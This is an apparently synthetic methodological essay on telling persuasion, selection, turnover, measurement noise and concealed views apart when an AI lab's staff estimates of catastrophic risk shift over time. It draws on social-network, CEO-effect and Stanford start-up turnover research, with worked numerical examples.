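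People with worried friends often become worried themselves later even if nobody persuades anybody, so this pattern does not by itself show persuasion. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, ask why Ian might jump off a bridge after his friend Joey does. Joey's example may have inspired him. They may instead have become friends because they both love roller coasters, and the taste for thrills behind that love may also have led each of them to jump. Or they may both be standing on a bridge that is collapsing. This literature calls influence between friends contagion, and the tendency of similar people to become friends homophily.

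Shalizi and Thomas's proof concerns homophily on a trait that nobody has measured. Suppose that Ana and Ben, two friends at a lab, both have a habit of following speculative arguments to their conclusions. The habit helped them become friends and also makes them prone to raise their estimates of catastrophic risk. Ana raises hers in March. This is evidence that she has the habit and, because Ben is her friend, that he has it too and will probably raise his own estimate. Ana's estimate in March therefore helps to predict Ben's in June, even if they never discuss the risk with each other.

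Adjusting for Ben's earlier answers does not separate influence from selection, and neither does assuming that all the relationships between the variables are linear. To separate the two, the analyst has to measure whatever part of the trait drives either the friendships or the answers, or make very strong assumptions about the form of those relationships.

Christakis and Fowler, who studied whether obesity spreads among friends, had proposed a way to tell influence from a shared cause. If Ben names Ana as a friend but she does not name him, influence should run mostly from her to him, whereas a shared cause should affect both alike. Shalizi and Thomas tested the idea on 400 simulated people who did not influence each other but had a hidden trait that shaped both their friendships and their behaviour. The same direction showed the larger apparent effect in about 77% of 5,000 runs, when a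 valid test would have given about 50%.

Influence can also be mistaken for an effect of personal traits. In another of their simulations, people copied their friends' choices at random, and friends tended to share a trait that had no effect on the choices. The trait soon predicted the choices anyway. A lab's safety researchers could likewise come to see risk differently from its engineers because members of each group talk mostly to one another, and a survey would seem to show that safety work makes people worried.

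Steglich and colleagues rely on strong assumptions. Their model assumes that people get opportunities to change at random moments between surveys. At each moment, only one person can change one friendship or move her behaviour by one step. The chance of each change depends on present friendships and behaviour and on traits the researchers have measured, but not on anything earlier. A computer simulates many such histories and finds the strengths of selection and influence that best fit the surveys.

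At the Scottish school, pupils became more like their friends in both smoking and drinking, according to the model. Pupils also seemed to choose friends with similar habits, but the evidence for this weakened once the model allowed for other reasons for friendship, such as having a friend in common. More than a third of the similarity in smoking that the model explained came from neither friends' influence nor the choice of friends with similar smoking habits. Which of these two mattered more for smoking depended on which of two standard measures of similarity the researchers used.

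Several of these assumptions would be doubtful in a lab. An alarming test result can change fifty people's minds in one afternoon, which is hard to describe as a series of separate small steps. The method also treats contacts outside the group as unimportant, although AI researchers have friends at rival labs, and it assumes that the survey measures everything without error. Steglich and colleagues warn that an unmeasured trait could distort the model's results, and that only an experiment could rule this out. If the trait leads people first to become friends and later to change their behaviour, the result looks like influence, but if the behaviour changes before the friendships form, it looks like selection.

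A lab is in a good position to run such an experiment. It could assign new recruits to suitable teams by lottery and then compare the stayers who were given worried teammates with those who were given calm ones. The lottery would make the two groups of stayers alike on average, even in unmeasured traits. Shalizi and Thomas also suggest a method that needs no experiment, which is to repeatedly split everyone into random halves and test whether one half's earlier answers predict the other half's later ones. They expect this method to have little statistical power, and news that reached some staff before others could probably look like influence.

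### Leaders who choose a stance first and hire for it

Suppose a lab's board decides in January to take extinction more seriously, and in April it hires a head of research who has warned about extinction for years. By autumn the lab's stance has changed. With influence weights, the formula attributes much of this change to her, although the board chose the new stance before it hired her. Similarly, a founder who adopts a new blueprint, a model of how employment in the firm should work, may cause many departures and hires that then look like the source of the change.

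Economists have argued about the same problem in ordinary companies. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, followed about 500 top managers who had worked for at least two large American firms, usually for at least three years in each. For every policy, such as how much a firm borrows, they estimated a fixed effect for each firm and each manager, after allowing for the year and the firm's circumstances. The method depends on managers who change firms, because researchers cannot tell which of a company's policies are due to a manager who has spent her whole career there.

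Adding the managers to the model raised the share of variation it explained by more than four percentage points on average, and by about 11 points for the number of acquisitions. The firms averaged about 0.7 acquisitions a year. A manager at the 25th percentile was associated with 0.49 fewer than expected, and one at the 75th with 0.44 more. Managers also seemed to keep their habits when they changed firms. A manager whose first firm had borrowed 1% more than expected was associated with about half a percent more borrowing than expected at the second.

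These results show that policies vary with the people in charge, but not that those people caused the policies. Bertrand and Schoar acknowledge that firms do not hire executives at random and that their study does not estimate a causal effect. They tested the timing by treating each manager as if she had joined her second firm three years earlier than she did. With the earlier date, her record at the first firm predicted almost nothing about the second firm's policies, so most of the change came after she arrived. They concede in a footnote that a board might have already chosen the new policy and waited for her to arrive before carrying it out.

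Unplanned departures avoid part of this problem, because no board chooses when a chief executive dies. *Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) compared these departures with ones that the firm or the executive had chosen. Company policies varied no more than usual after unplanned departures but changed by an abnormally large amount after chosen ones, especially where the board probably had many candidates. The paper also found no sign that managers carry a style from one employer to another. A post by Small (2011), *Managers Who Lack Style*, summarises an earlier version of the work, which used 8,615 firms and found no significant abnormal changes in growth, investment, borrowing or profitability after deaths, illness and, in some of the analysis, ordinary retirements.

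They interpret this to mean that boards choose managers for the style they want. The new manager may still matter, since the board needs someone who can carry out the policy, but replacing her would change little if the board would look for someone like her.

An average near zero can also hide large effects in opposite directions. Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2026), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, collected 449 deaths of chief executives at American listed firms between 1980 and 2012, 152 of them sudden. Share prices moved little on average over the four days around a sudden death, but they fell by at least 13% in a tenth of cases and rose by at least 11% in another tenth. Profitability also changed little on average, but the spread between firms was unusually wide. Fee and colleagues had only 109 deaths and combined sudden ones with those that followed an illness. Jenter and colleagues also found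 nothing unusual in performance after deaths that followed an illness. The newer evidence makes it hard to argue that individual leaders don't matter, though it concerns profits and share prices more than policy.

Even a sudden death shows only how the person who died differed from her successor, and the board still chooses the successor. If a lab replaces a worried research chief with an equally worried one, its stance may stay the same either because research chiefs have no influence or because the board found a close match. There are also too few frontier labs for a study of this kind. It is more practical to date the decision. Board minutes, draft policies and job advertisements could show whether the lab adopted its new stance before it began looking for the person who later appeared to bring it. Unplanned absences, such as a long illness, would add a little evidence.

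### Tenure, hiring year and calendar date

People may become more worried the longer they work at a lab, as they absorb its culture. Later recruits may arrive more worried than earlier ones. Events in a given year may also make everyone more worried. A regression cannot separate these three effects to show which matters most, because the calendar year always equals the year of hiring plus the years worked since.

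Suppose everyone at a lab, whenever they were hired, puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% in 2024, 12% in 2025 and 14% in 2026. One explanation is that events alone raise estimates by 2 points a year. Another is that events have no effect, but each year at the lab adds 2 points and each year's recruits start 2 points higher than the previous year's. Under the second explanation, by 2026 someone hired in 2023 has gained 6 points at the lab, while someone hired in 2025 has gained only 2 but started 4 points higher. Both explanations, and any mixture of them, fit every answer exactly, so surveying more people would not show which is right.

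Firebaugh's method from the previous section avoids the problem by using birth year and survey year but not age. Its estimate of change within generations therefore combines the effects of growing older with the effects of events. Bertrand and Schoar face a similar difficulty when they report that executives born earlier behave more conservatively. In any given year those executives are also older, so their caution could come from their age or their generation.

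Sudden shifts are easier to interpret than gradual trends. If people hired in every year jump by 8 points in the same spring, a steady effect of tenure cannot explain it. Interpreting a gradual trend requires data from outside the lab, for example from people who turned down its job offers. Suppose these people follow the same news as the lab's staff and become 1.5 points more worried each year, while staff who stay at the lab become 2.0 points more worried. Working at the lab then accounts for 0.5 points a year, if the news affects both groups equally and the outsiders' own jobs have no effect. Assuming that the news affects both groups equally is a strong assumption if the news comes from inside the lab.

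### Noise that looks like updating

A person with a settled view will not give exactly the same number every time. Suppose each person's answers vary randomly around her settled view, typically by about 5 points (the standard deviation). In a team of 50 stayers, the average will then typically move by about 1 point between two surveys even if nobody changes her mind (5 × √2 ÷ √50), so a one-point rise is not evidence that anyone did. In a lab with 5,000 stayers, the average will typically move by about 0.1 points.

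The error is larger if we follow only the most worried people. Suppose the lab's average is 15%, and settled views have a standard deviation of 10 points around it. The variance of the settled views is then 100 and that of the noise is 25, so settled views account for 80% of the variation in answers. People who answer 45% are 30 points above the average, but because of regression to the mean, we should expect them to be only about 24 points above it when asked again, at 39%. A researcher who followed them would report that their worry had fallen by about 6 points, even though their settled views had not changed.

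Noise in the answers can produce a stayer term and a leaver term even when no one's settled view changes and the leavers' views are the same as everyone else's. For example, 100 people might all have a settled view of 10%, but answer 5% in a good week and 15% in a bad one. In the first survey, half of them are having a bad week, and 20 of those quit soon afterwards. The 80 who stay averaged 8.75% in that survey. By the second survey their moods have evened out and they average 10%. The stayer term is therefore +1.25 points and the leaver term is −1.25 points.

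The lab can measure this noise by asking the same people the same question twice within two weeks. It can also use the average of several surveys as a baseline. To study the most worried staff, it should identify them in one survey and measure change starting from the next one, so that the exaggerated first answers are not the starting point.

In studies of leadership, chance can also look like the effect of individual leaders. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial “style”*, reran Bertrand and Schoar's analysis after randomly reassigning managers' periods of service among firms. The random assignments produced evidence of personal style that was generally as strong as the evidence from the real ones. Carow (2024), in *A critical assessment of the two-way fixed-effects model*, reviews a related dispute. Fitza found that chief executives appeared to explain about 18% of the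 variation in company performance, but that random data would give about 13%. Quigley and Graffin used a different statistical model and estimated the random part at 0.1%. Fitza then defended his original result.

Carow also showed that reshuffling can miss real individual effects, because the shuffled data may look as good as the real data when few people change firms. He recommends shuffling the real data and comparing the result with that of shuffling simulated data in which individuals have known effects. Anyone who credits a lab's new tone to a new executive could try something similar by assigning her arrival to random other dates and checking how often an equally large change follows.

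### Staff who conceal their views

Suppose 100 employees who stay at the lab all believe the risk is 20%, but 60 of them answer 5% on a survey because they fear for their careers. The average answer is 11%. Then the chief executive publicly puts the risk at 20%, and only ten employees still answer 5%. The average rises to 18.5%. This 7.5-point rise counts as within-person change, even though nobody's belief about the risk has changed.

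Staff should answer more honestly if an outside organisation runs the survey and promises to keep individual answers from the employer. Randomised response gives stronger protection. Each employee secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she answers "yes" whatever she thinks, and if it lands tails, she answers truthfully whether she puts the risk above 10%. If 65% say "yes", about 50 of those 65 points come from heads and the other 15 from the half who got tails, so about 30% of staff put the risk above 10%. Nobody can tell from a "yes" what any one person believes. But the coin adds noise, and the method estimates only the group's share, not which individuals changed their answers between two dates, so it works best as a check on a named panel. If the share of the panel putting the risk above 10% rises sharply while the coin-toss estimate stays level, people have probably become more candid.

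### How fast turnover can move an average

The speed of a change can rule out turnover as the direct cause, because people take time to join and leave. Suppose a lab doubles in size every year and loses 20% of its staff a year, both at a steady rate. After T years, it has 2^T times as many people as it started with. Of the original staff, 0.8^T remain and 1 − 0.8^T have left. Those who remain make up 0.8^T ÷ 2^T, or 0.4^T, of the lab, and joiners make up the other 1 − 0.4^T.

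In one week (T = 1/52), joiners amount to 1.7% of the staff and leavers to 0.4%. If the joiners are 30 points more worried than the stayers, they raise the average by about half a point. If the leavers were 30 points less worried than the stayers, their departure raises it by just over a tenth of a point. The table gives the combined effect of these two gaps over longer periods.

| Period | Joiners' share of later staff | Leavers' share of original staff | Rise in the average (points) |
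|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1.7% | 0.4% | 0.7 |
| One month | 7.4% | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| Three months | 20.5% | 5.4% | 7.8 |
| One year | 60.0% | 20.0% | 24.0 |

Even if every new hire answered 100% and everyone who stayed answered 0%, a week's hiring would raise the average by less than 2 points, so a 5-point jump within a week needs another explanation. But over a year, turnover at such a lab could produce almost any change that a survey is likely to find, so a slow drift does not help to distinguish the causes.

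The calculation assumes steady hiring, so an analyst should replace these rates with the dates when staff actually joined and left. A takeover of another company, a mass walkout or a large graduate intake can greatly change the staff in a few days. The analyst should also check that the jump is too large to be sampling error. If two surveys each use a fresh sample of 100 people, and answers have a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 2.1 points, so a 3-point jump could easily be chance.

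A fast jump that passes these checks still has several possible causes. People may have changed their minds or become more candid, or the survey's wording may have changed. Turnover may also have acted indirectly, since a single alarming resignation can change hundreds of minds within days. The limit also applies only to an average that counts everyone equally. If the average is weighted by influence, a new chief executive who holds 40% of the influence and is 30 points more worried than her predecessor immediately moves it by 12 points.

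## What the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies found about changes of model and staff turnover

When a company's leaders change how it works, some employees leave as a result. Someone who later compares the old and new staff lists could wrongly conclude that turnover caused the change. Some of the most detailed evidence on this comes from the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, a study of young technology firms in Silicon Valley that James Baron and Michael Hannan founded at Stanford's business school in 1994. The project had produced about ten papers by the end of 2006, according to Rigoglioso (2007), who wrote about it for the school.

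### The firms and the interviews

*The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996) describes how the researchers used two commercial directories to find 676 technology companies with headquarters in Silicon Valley, at least ten employees and no more than ten years of history. They wanted firms young enough for their founders to remember the beginning. Of the 250 they approached, 100 agreed to take part. Most worked in software, computer hardware, telecommunications, semiconductors or medical technology, and half were less than six years old. Firms that had already failed could not take part, so the sample overrepresents survivors.

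Accounts of the project's size range from 100 to 200 firms, mainly because it kept growing. The 1996 paper analyses the first 100 and mentions another 72 that had since agreed to join, while course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare count 75 additions. *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) gives a total of 173: 109 firms from the original list, 42 from the next year's directory and 22 very young ones that the researchers found by following the business press. They had contacted 376 companies, so a little under half took part. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Commitment Counts* gives 167 firms. Rigoglioso gives "more than 150", perhaps because the researchers could classify both the founder's and the chief executive's model in only 153. The figure of 200 in the Benton Institute's *Yes, Silicon Valley, Sometimes You Need More Bureaucracy* may include the internet companies and other young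 firms that joined in 1997 and 1998.

Business and doctoral students interviewed each chief executive for about 45 minutes, a founder nominated by the chief executive for an hour, and the manager responsible for personnel for 90 minutes. They asked founders whether they had started out with "an organizational model or blueprint in mind", and chief executives whether they had one at the time of the interview. About two-thirds of the founders in the first 100 firms could describe some kind of blueprint for employment. One founder who rejected the idea called models "a source of failure for start-ups".

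### Three dimensions, five blueprints

The researchers read the interview transcripts and found that the founders' answers differed along three dimensions. The interviewers had not given founders a list of models to choose from.

"Attachment" means whatever keeps employees at the firm. Some founders wanted a family-like emotional bond, which the researchers call "love". One of these founders recalled that Hewlett-Packard co-founder Bill Hewlett still flipped hamburgers at the company picnic. Other founders expected people to stay for interesting work, and a few relied on money alone.

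Coordination and control is how the firm makes sure people do the right work. Founders could rely on colleagues and a shared culture, on the professional standards scientists bring with them, on formal procedures, or on personal supervision by the boss.

Selection is what the firm looks for when it hires. A founder might want skills for an immediate task, long-term potential, or a good fit with the firm's values and existing staff.

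Three kinds of attachment, four of control and three of selection make 36 possible combinations. The researchers treat five of them as basic blueprints because they are common or coherent enough. The table shows how often each blueprint occurs among the founders of the 153 firms with complete classifications. The last column also counts founders whose models differed from exactly one blueprint on a single dimension.

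| Blueprint | Attachment | Control | Selection | Exact match | With near matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Work | Peers and culture | Skills | 33% | 33% |
| Star | Work | Professional standards | Potential | 8% | 10% |
| Commitment | Love | Peers and culture | Fit | 7% | 14% |
| Bureaucracy | Work | Formal procedures | Skills | 5% | 6% |
| Autocracy | Money | Direct oversight | Skills | 4% | 7% |
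| None of these | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | 42% | 31% |

The engineering figure is probably too high. When a founder's answer did not clearly favour another option, the coders chose work, peer control and skills, which together make up the engineering blueprint. Two researchers classified every interview independently and usually settled disagreements with the same defaults. A founder with no definite model could therefore be recorded as an engineering founder.

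The categories also changed between papers. The 1996 paper used four blueprints, including a "factory" model that autocracy and bureaucracy later replaced. Among the first 100 firms, 16 founders exactly matched the commitment blueprint, but the 2001 paper has only 11 exact matches among 153 firms. The definition of that blueprint had barely changed, so the researchers had probably reclassified some of the interviews. Random classification errors would usually make the link between blueprints and turnover look weaker than it is, but they are also a reason not to draw strong conclusions from any one firm's history.

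Baron and colleagues measured change by counting the dimensions on which the chief executive's blueprint differed from the founder's. A firm that went from love to work, from peer control to formal procedures, and from fit to skills would score three, the maximum. Including near matches, 6% of founders and 20% of chief executives held the bureaucracy blueprint, although no firm moved to it from the commitment blueprint. Commitment was the most durable of the five blueprints, and 71% of the firms that started with it kept it, while only about half of the star and engineering firms kept theirs.

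Firms that changed leader often changed blueprint too. Among firms with turnover data, 77% of those run by a chief executive who was not a founder had changed their blueprint on at least one dimension, and 40% on two or more. Among those still run by a founder, the figures were 43% and 12%. These founders had not necessarily changed their own minds, because a different member of the founding team may have described the original blueprint.

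### How much turnover rose

The personnel managers of 101 firms supplied usable turnover rates for some or all of the years from 1991 to 1994, and a few added the first half of 1995. This gave Baron and colleagues 327 observations, each covering one firm in one period. They telephoned some of the managers to check what the rate meant, and most of those managers had calculated the share of employees present at the start of the year who had left by the end. The average rate was 13% a year and the median 10%.

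A few firms had very high rates, so the researchers analysed the square root of turnover, which reduces the effect of extreme values. Their simplest regression, on the 93 firms with data on both blueprints and turnover, is

√(turnover in %) = 2.594 + 0.660 × dimensions changed

Squaring the result gives the fitted turnover rate:

| Dimensions changed | Square root | Annual turnover |
|---|---|---|
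| 0 | 2.594 | 6.7% |
| 1 | 3.254 | 10.6% |
| 2 | 3.914 | 15.3% |
| 3 | 4.574 | 20.9% |

A firm that changed on all three dimensions therefore had turnover about 14 percentage points higher than a firm that changed on none. *Labor Pains* mistakenly gives this difference as 3.92 points, less than a third of the correct figure, because it squares 3 × 0.660 without first adding the constant. The fitted rates are somewhat lower than the average rates, because squaring an average gives a smaller number than averaging the squares. If the firms vary equally around the fitted line, correcting for this adds about 3 points to each row and leaves the 14-point gap unchanged.

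Other differences between the firms explain little of this. Baron and colleagues still found an effect of 0.644 per dimension after controlling for the founder's blueprint and the firm's age, size, industry, venture funding and time on the stock market. The effect fell to 0.523 when they also controlled for the chief executive's current blueprint. Some of the extra turnover came from the model firms changed to, because autocratic firms lose more people whether or not they have changed.

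Replacing the chief executive seemed to matter mainly because it brought a new blueprint. When the regression left out changes to the blueprint, a change of chief executive during the year was associated with a rise of 0.687 in the square root of turnover. When it included the number of blueprint dimensions that changed, this figure fell to 0.280 and was no longer distinguishable from chance, while the effect of changing the blueprint stayed almost the same. Turnover after a change of model also tended to be higher in firms still under their first chief executive, which hints that employees take a new model worse from the leader who gave them the old one. But a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

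Turnover also depended on which models a firm moved between. It was unusually high in the five firms that gave up a commitment or star blueprint for a mixture that fitted none of the basic types. It was just as high in eight firms that replaced one unusual blueprint with another. Moves to bureaucracy also tended to raise turnover. But the one firm that went from bureaucracy to engineering lost fewer people than the firms that had kept their original model. One firm is weak evidence, but the result fits the researchers' view that a change staff welcome can more than make up for the disruption. A lab that changes its stance on catastrophic risk might similarly lose many people or hardly any, depending on whether its staff prefer the new stance.

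### Who left

Baron and colleagues suspected "old guard disenchantment". Long-serving employees had the most to lose when the founder's way of working changed, because they had learned it, owed their standing to it, and may have taken it as a promise about how the firm would treat them.

The people leaving might instead have been new recruits. A firm's reputation lags behind its practices, so people may join expecting the old company, find that it has changed, and quit within months. The researchers credit Craig Olson with prompting them to consider this possibility.

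The firms had not reported how long the leavers had worked there, so Baron and colleagues looked at how long current employees had. If a firm replaces 20 of its 100 employees in a year, the veterans' share of staff falls by 20 percentage points when all the leavers are veterans, but does not fall when they are all recent hires. The researchers therefore compared firms with similar recent turnover, age and size. For each dimension on which the blueprint had changed, the share of employees with six months' service or less was 5.1 points higher, and the share with at least five years' service was 4.6 points lower. The result was similar when they excluded firms less than five years old.

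This supports the old-guard explanation, but not conclusively, because the comparison adjusts for turnover in only about the last two years. A firm that kept losing its new recruits in 1988 and 1989 would also have few five-year veterans in 1994, even if none of its senior people had left. Baron and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory.

It also doesn't show why people left. The turnover rate combines resignations with dismissals, and a chief executive who introduces formal procedures may push out early employees who lack the skills for them. Baron and colleagues suspect that venture capitalists sometimes encouraged such replacements. Disenchantment is a plausible explanation for the pattern, but nobody asked the people who left about it.

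The extra departures seem to have reduced revenue. In 54 firms with complete data, higher turnover predicted lower revenue two years later, after controlling for current revenue, workforce growth, the firm's age and any change of blueprint. For a firm that would otherwise have taken in $16 million, an extra ten percentage points of annual turnover was associated with about $3 million less.

### Whether the new model came first

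Baron and colleagues did not know when a firm had changed its blueprint. They compared its blueprint at founding with its blueprint at the interview in 1994 or 1995, and their turnover figures begin in 1991. A firm that lost half of its engineers in 1992 and brought in formal procedures in 1994 to stop the losses would appear in the data as having both a changed blueprint and high turnover.

The researchers give several reasons for thinking that turnover rarely led firms to change their model. Many people they interviewed described changes in the firm's culture as divisive, but nobody mentioned changing the model because too many or too few people were leaving. Some changes would also have been unlikely responses to turnover. For example, the one firm that moved from a mixed blueprint to autocracy had very high turnover, but a chief executive who is losing staff is unlikely to respond by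 becoming an autocrat. The researchers also checked whether a crisis might have caused both the new model and the departures. The effect of the blueprint remained when they allowed for falls of 10% or more in the number of employees, and for founders' reports of layoffs, financial or legal trouble, and executive departures.

The interviews are probably the best of this evidence, because the people who made the changes gave their own reasons. But those people may not have recognised a gradual process. Suppose a start-up doubles in size and fills its management with people from large companies. The new managers bring their habits, and three years later the chief executive describes a bureaucratic blueprint as her own. Turnover would then have produced the new model, even though nobody decided to adopt it because of turnover.

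The researchers also found that the chief executive's departure no longer predicted turnover once they controlled for the change of blueprint. This is evidence that new leaders disrupt a firm by changing its blueprint. It is weaker evidence about the order of events, because a firm that replaced its leader and its blueprint after a wave of resignations could show the same pattern.

Founders' memories are another weak point. Pforr and Schröder's objection to measuring past attitudes by recall applies here, since a founder may describe a more bureaucratic beginning if the firm has since become bureaucratic. The researchers' earlier work on the same firms provides a good reply. The founder's remembered blueprint predicted how many managers and administrators the firm later had, while the current chief executive's blueprint did not. If people had been adjusting their stories to suit the present,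 the chief executive's blueprint should have been the better predictor. Some founders also admitted that their original ideas had been naive. The recollections therefore probably contain real information, although Baron and colleagues still call their findings about changes of model "suggestive, not definitive".

So *Labor Pains* supports, at most, the conclusion that changes of model probably caused some of the extra departures. It does not show that the change came before the departures in most firms.

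### Failure, flotation and the "three times" figure

In October 2006 Hannan, Baron, Greta Hsu and Özgecan Koçak published a study of what happened to the firms afterwards. Rigoglioso's article about it reports that companies were three times more likely to fail if they had altered the founder's blueprint, a figure that has become popular in writing about start-ups. She also reports that their long-term stock valuations were "nearly six times lower", which presumably means about a sixth as high. Replacing a founding chief executive with an outsider slowed stock price growth for a time but did not by itself significantly raise the failure rate.

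The article does not say how many firms failed, over what period, or how precise the estimate is. Suppose "three times" is a ratio of annual failure rates, as is usual in survival studies. If 4% of the unchanged firms failed each year, 12% of the changed ones would. Over five years, 18% of the unchanged firms and 47% of the changed ones would fail, a ratio of 2.6. A reader who took the figure to mean three times as many failures over the whole period would therefore overstate the difference, and more so the longer the period. The article also wrongly describes the firms as founded since 1994, when the first 100 were founded between 1984 and 1992.

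The order of events is clearer for failure than for turnover. Chief executives were interviewed while they were running their firms, so the new blueprint came before the failure. But the firm's troubles may have come before both. Hannan told Rigoglioso that companies often change how they manage employees "as a cost-cutting measure", and some founders and chief executives described pressure from investors during a financial squeeze. A company running out of money is likely to change its model and also likely to fail, even if the new model does no harm.

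Another problem with comparing valuations is that only public firms have a stock price, and the founding blueprint seems to have also affected which firms went public. Commitment firms were the most likely to do so, according to MIT Sloan Management Review, which is surprising in an industry so dependent on technical stars.

Later research on founders shows how misleading such comparisons can be. In *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, Ewens and Marx found that venture-backed start-ups that replaced a founder did worse on average. They then estimated the effect of replacement using changes that 14 American states made between 1995 and 2016 to their laws on non-compete agreements, which stop people from leaving to join a rival. These changes made outside executives easier or harder to hire, for reasons unrelated to any particular start-up's performance. Measured this way, replacing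 a founder improved performance. The simple comparison had probably been negative because investors tend to replace founders at companies that are already struggling. Nobody has done the same for changes of blueprint, so earlier trouble could explain most of the tripled rate of failure.

### Successors and missing founders

A founder's influence can also persist in the jobs that the first employees held. In 2007, Burton and Beckman called this a position imprint, meaning that the first person in a job shapes what colleagues expect of everyone who holds it later. For example, if a start-up's first head of marketing was an engineer, colleagues may expect later heads of marketing to know engineering. They found the lowest turnover among people who resembled the first holder and had the usual background for the job. Even among people whose background was unusual for the job, those who resembled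 the first holder had lower turnover.

At a lab, this could preserve a view through several changes of staff. If the first head of safety saw extinction as the central problem, a successor who cares mainly about privacy might find that her colleagues keep bringing her questions about extinction, and leave within a year. A list of names would show two changes of personnel, even though the role had not lastingly changed. Applying position imprints to opinions is an extrapolation, since they concern people's backgrounds.

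*The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention* (Kim and Kim, 2026) used US Census records that link employees to employers and found that turnover rises significantly after a founder leaves. The study paid particular attention to founders who had died prematurely, which makes it better evidence about timing, because boards did not choose when those founders left. The effect was stronger in older and larger start-ups, and among employees who had worked with the founder for longer or were the same sex as the founder.

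The stronger effect on longtime colleagues resembles the old-guard pattern in *Labor Pains*. The two studies differ more on the role of leaders. Baron and colleagues found that a new chief executive made little difference to turnover unless the model changed, while Kim and Kim found that losing a founder was enough to make people leave. These findings agree if a founder's death leads to a new model, as it may. People may also leave because they had joined to work with that founder. Census records don't include firms' models, so they can't show which explanation is right.

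Kim and Kim (2024), in *Founder Turnover and Organizational Change*, found that start-ups became less likely to change after a founder died, especially if the death came during a recession. Murray, in *Founder Turnover Can Leave Startups Stranded*, quotes Minjae Kim's explanation that departing founders "take certain capabilities with them", which a company may need to change direction. A change that follows a founder's departure therefore does not necessarily mean that the founder was holding it back.

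Early employees can also be hard to replace. *Early Joiners* (2023) used premature deaths to compare the effects of losing non-founders who joined a start-up in its first year with the effects of losing people who joined later. Losing an early joiner reduced revenue and employment for at least ten years, while losing a later one had only a small, temporary effect. If early joiners influence a lab's stance as much as they seem to influence a firm's performance, an analyst should give them larger influence weights than their job titles suggest.

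### From employment models to views on risk

The effect Baron and colleagues measured would be large enough to change a lab's average view. If the fitted turnover rates held for four years, 76% of the original staff would remain at a firm that kept its blueprint, but only 39% at one that changed it on all three dimensions. If the people who leave a lab put the risk of catastrophe 5 points higher than those who stay, the leaver term in the formula for stayers, joiners and leavers would be −1.2 points at the unchanged lab (0.24 × −5) and −3.0 points at the changed one (0.61 × −5). Changing the blueprint would therefore lower the average by an extra 1.8 points without changing anyone's estimate.

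A change of blueprint could also affect who joins, because selection is one of the blueprint's three dimensions. A lab that stops hiring for fit with its mission and starts hiring for programming skill has changed its blueprint, and will probably recruit people with different views on risk. The Stanford researchers did not measure the views of recruits or of anyone else below the chief executive, so their data cannot show how much of a firm's change came from employees who stayed and changed their minds.

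The effect may also be larger or smaller at a frontier lab. The median firm in *Labor Pains* had about 40 employees, and in the early 1990s its engineers had plenty of other start-ups to choose from. Employees in a company that small probably know the founder personally, which is much less likely in a lab with several thousand staff. Kim and Kim found that founders matter more in larger start-ups, which suggests that company size alone does not remove the effect, but their finding is about losing a founder rather than changing the model.

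The biggest difference is that an employment blueprint does not include a view about danger. A lab could replace informal control by colleagues with formal procedures simply because it had grown, while its leaders' views on extinction stayed the same. If early employees had joined when the lab was small and mostly attracted people worried about AI, and they left because they disliked the new procedures, the average level of worry among staff would fall even though neither the procedures nor the departures had anything to do with risk.

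## Selection, socialisation and replacement in other organisations and in politics

The Stanford researchers knew how many employees had left each firm but not what those employees thought. Researchers who study accountants, office workers, legislators and the general public have followed the values, language, votes or survey answers of the same people over time. Their work better shows when a group changes because its members change their views or behaviour and when it changes because new members replace them. But they measured very different things, which makes it hard to compare, for example, a shift in votes with a shift in vocabulary.

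### Attraction, selection and attrition

In *The People Make the Place* (1987), the psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued that an organisation's character comes from the kinds of people in it. People apply to organisations that seem to suit them (attraction), managers hire the applicants who seem to fit (selection), and people who turn out not to fit leave (attrition). The staff therefore grow more alike. Since founders make the first hires, their personalities can influence an organisation long after they have gone.

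Attrition alone can move a lab's average estimate of risk a long way. Suppose 60 of a lab's 100 employees put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and the other 40 put it at 5%, so the average is 14%. Each year, 10% of the worried employees quit, along with 30% of the calm ones, who feel out of place. If the lab fills the gaps with recruits in the same proportions as the people who remain, the average reaches 17.6% after five years without anyone changing their mind.

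Schneider and colleagues tested the prediction about similarity in 1998, using personality data on about 13,000 managers in 142 organisations. Personality differed between organisations by more than chance would explain. The evidence on attraction is weaker. In the experiment in *Do People Make the Place?*, people chose between job offers from two organisations. The groups who chose each organisation differed in their need for achievement, but not in any other need that the researchers measured.

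We would also expect staff to be similar if organisations changed people after hiring them. To separate selection from socialisation, researchers have to measure people on arrival and then follow them.

### Newcomers who adapt and newcomers who leave

Chatman (1991), in *Matching People and Organizations*, followed 171 new auditors at eight of the largest American accounting firms. She compared each recruit's values with the firm's at entry and again about a year later. Recruits whose values already matched the firm's adjusted to it faster, and those with the closest match were more satisfied and stayed longer, much as Schneider would have predicted. But recruits who went through the most vigorous socialisation ended up fitting better than the others, so the firms seem to have changed people as well as selected them. Some of this effect may still be selection, because auditors who already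 like a firm may seek out more of its mentors and social events.

The University of Arizona thesis *Selection-socialization control in auditing firms* reports no sign that people's perceived values became more similar the longer they had been with an auditing firm. This result and the one it appears to contradict could both be right if socialisation happens mostly in the first few months. Someone with ten years' service would then be no closer to the firm's values than someone with two.

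A study of office email, *Enculturation Trajectories* (Srivastava, Goldberg and colleagues, 2018), supports this timing. The researchers obtained 10.24 million internal messages that 601 employees of a mid-sized American technology firm exchanged between 2009 and 2014. For each month, they sorted the words each employee sent, and separately the words each received, into 64 categories, such as pronouns, negations and swear words. They chose categories of style because two engineers fixing the same fault will use the same technical terms even if they have nothing else in common.

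The researchers then compared the two sets of proportions using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. An employee's cultural fit is

fit = −log(divergence between words sent and words received)

so it rises as her style approaches that of the people she writes to. At this firm, swearing was the category in which people adapted to one another most.

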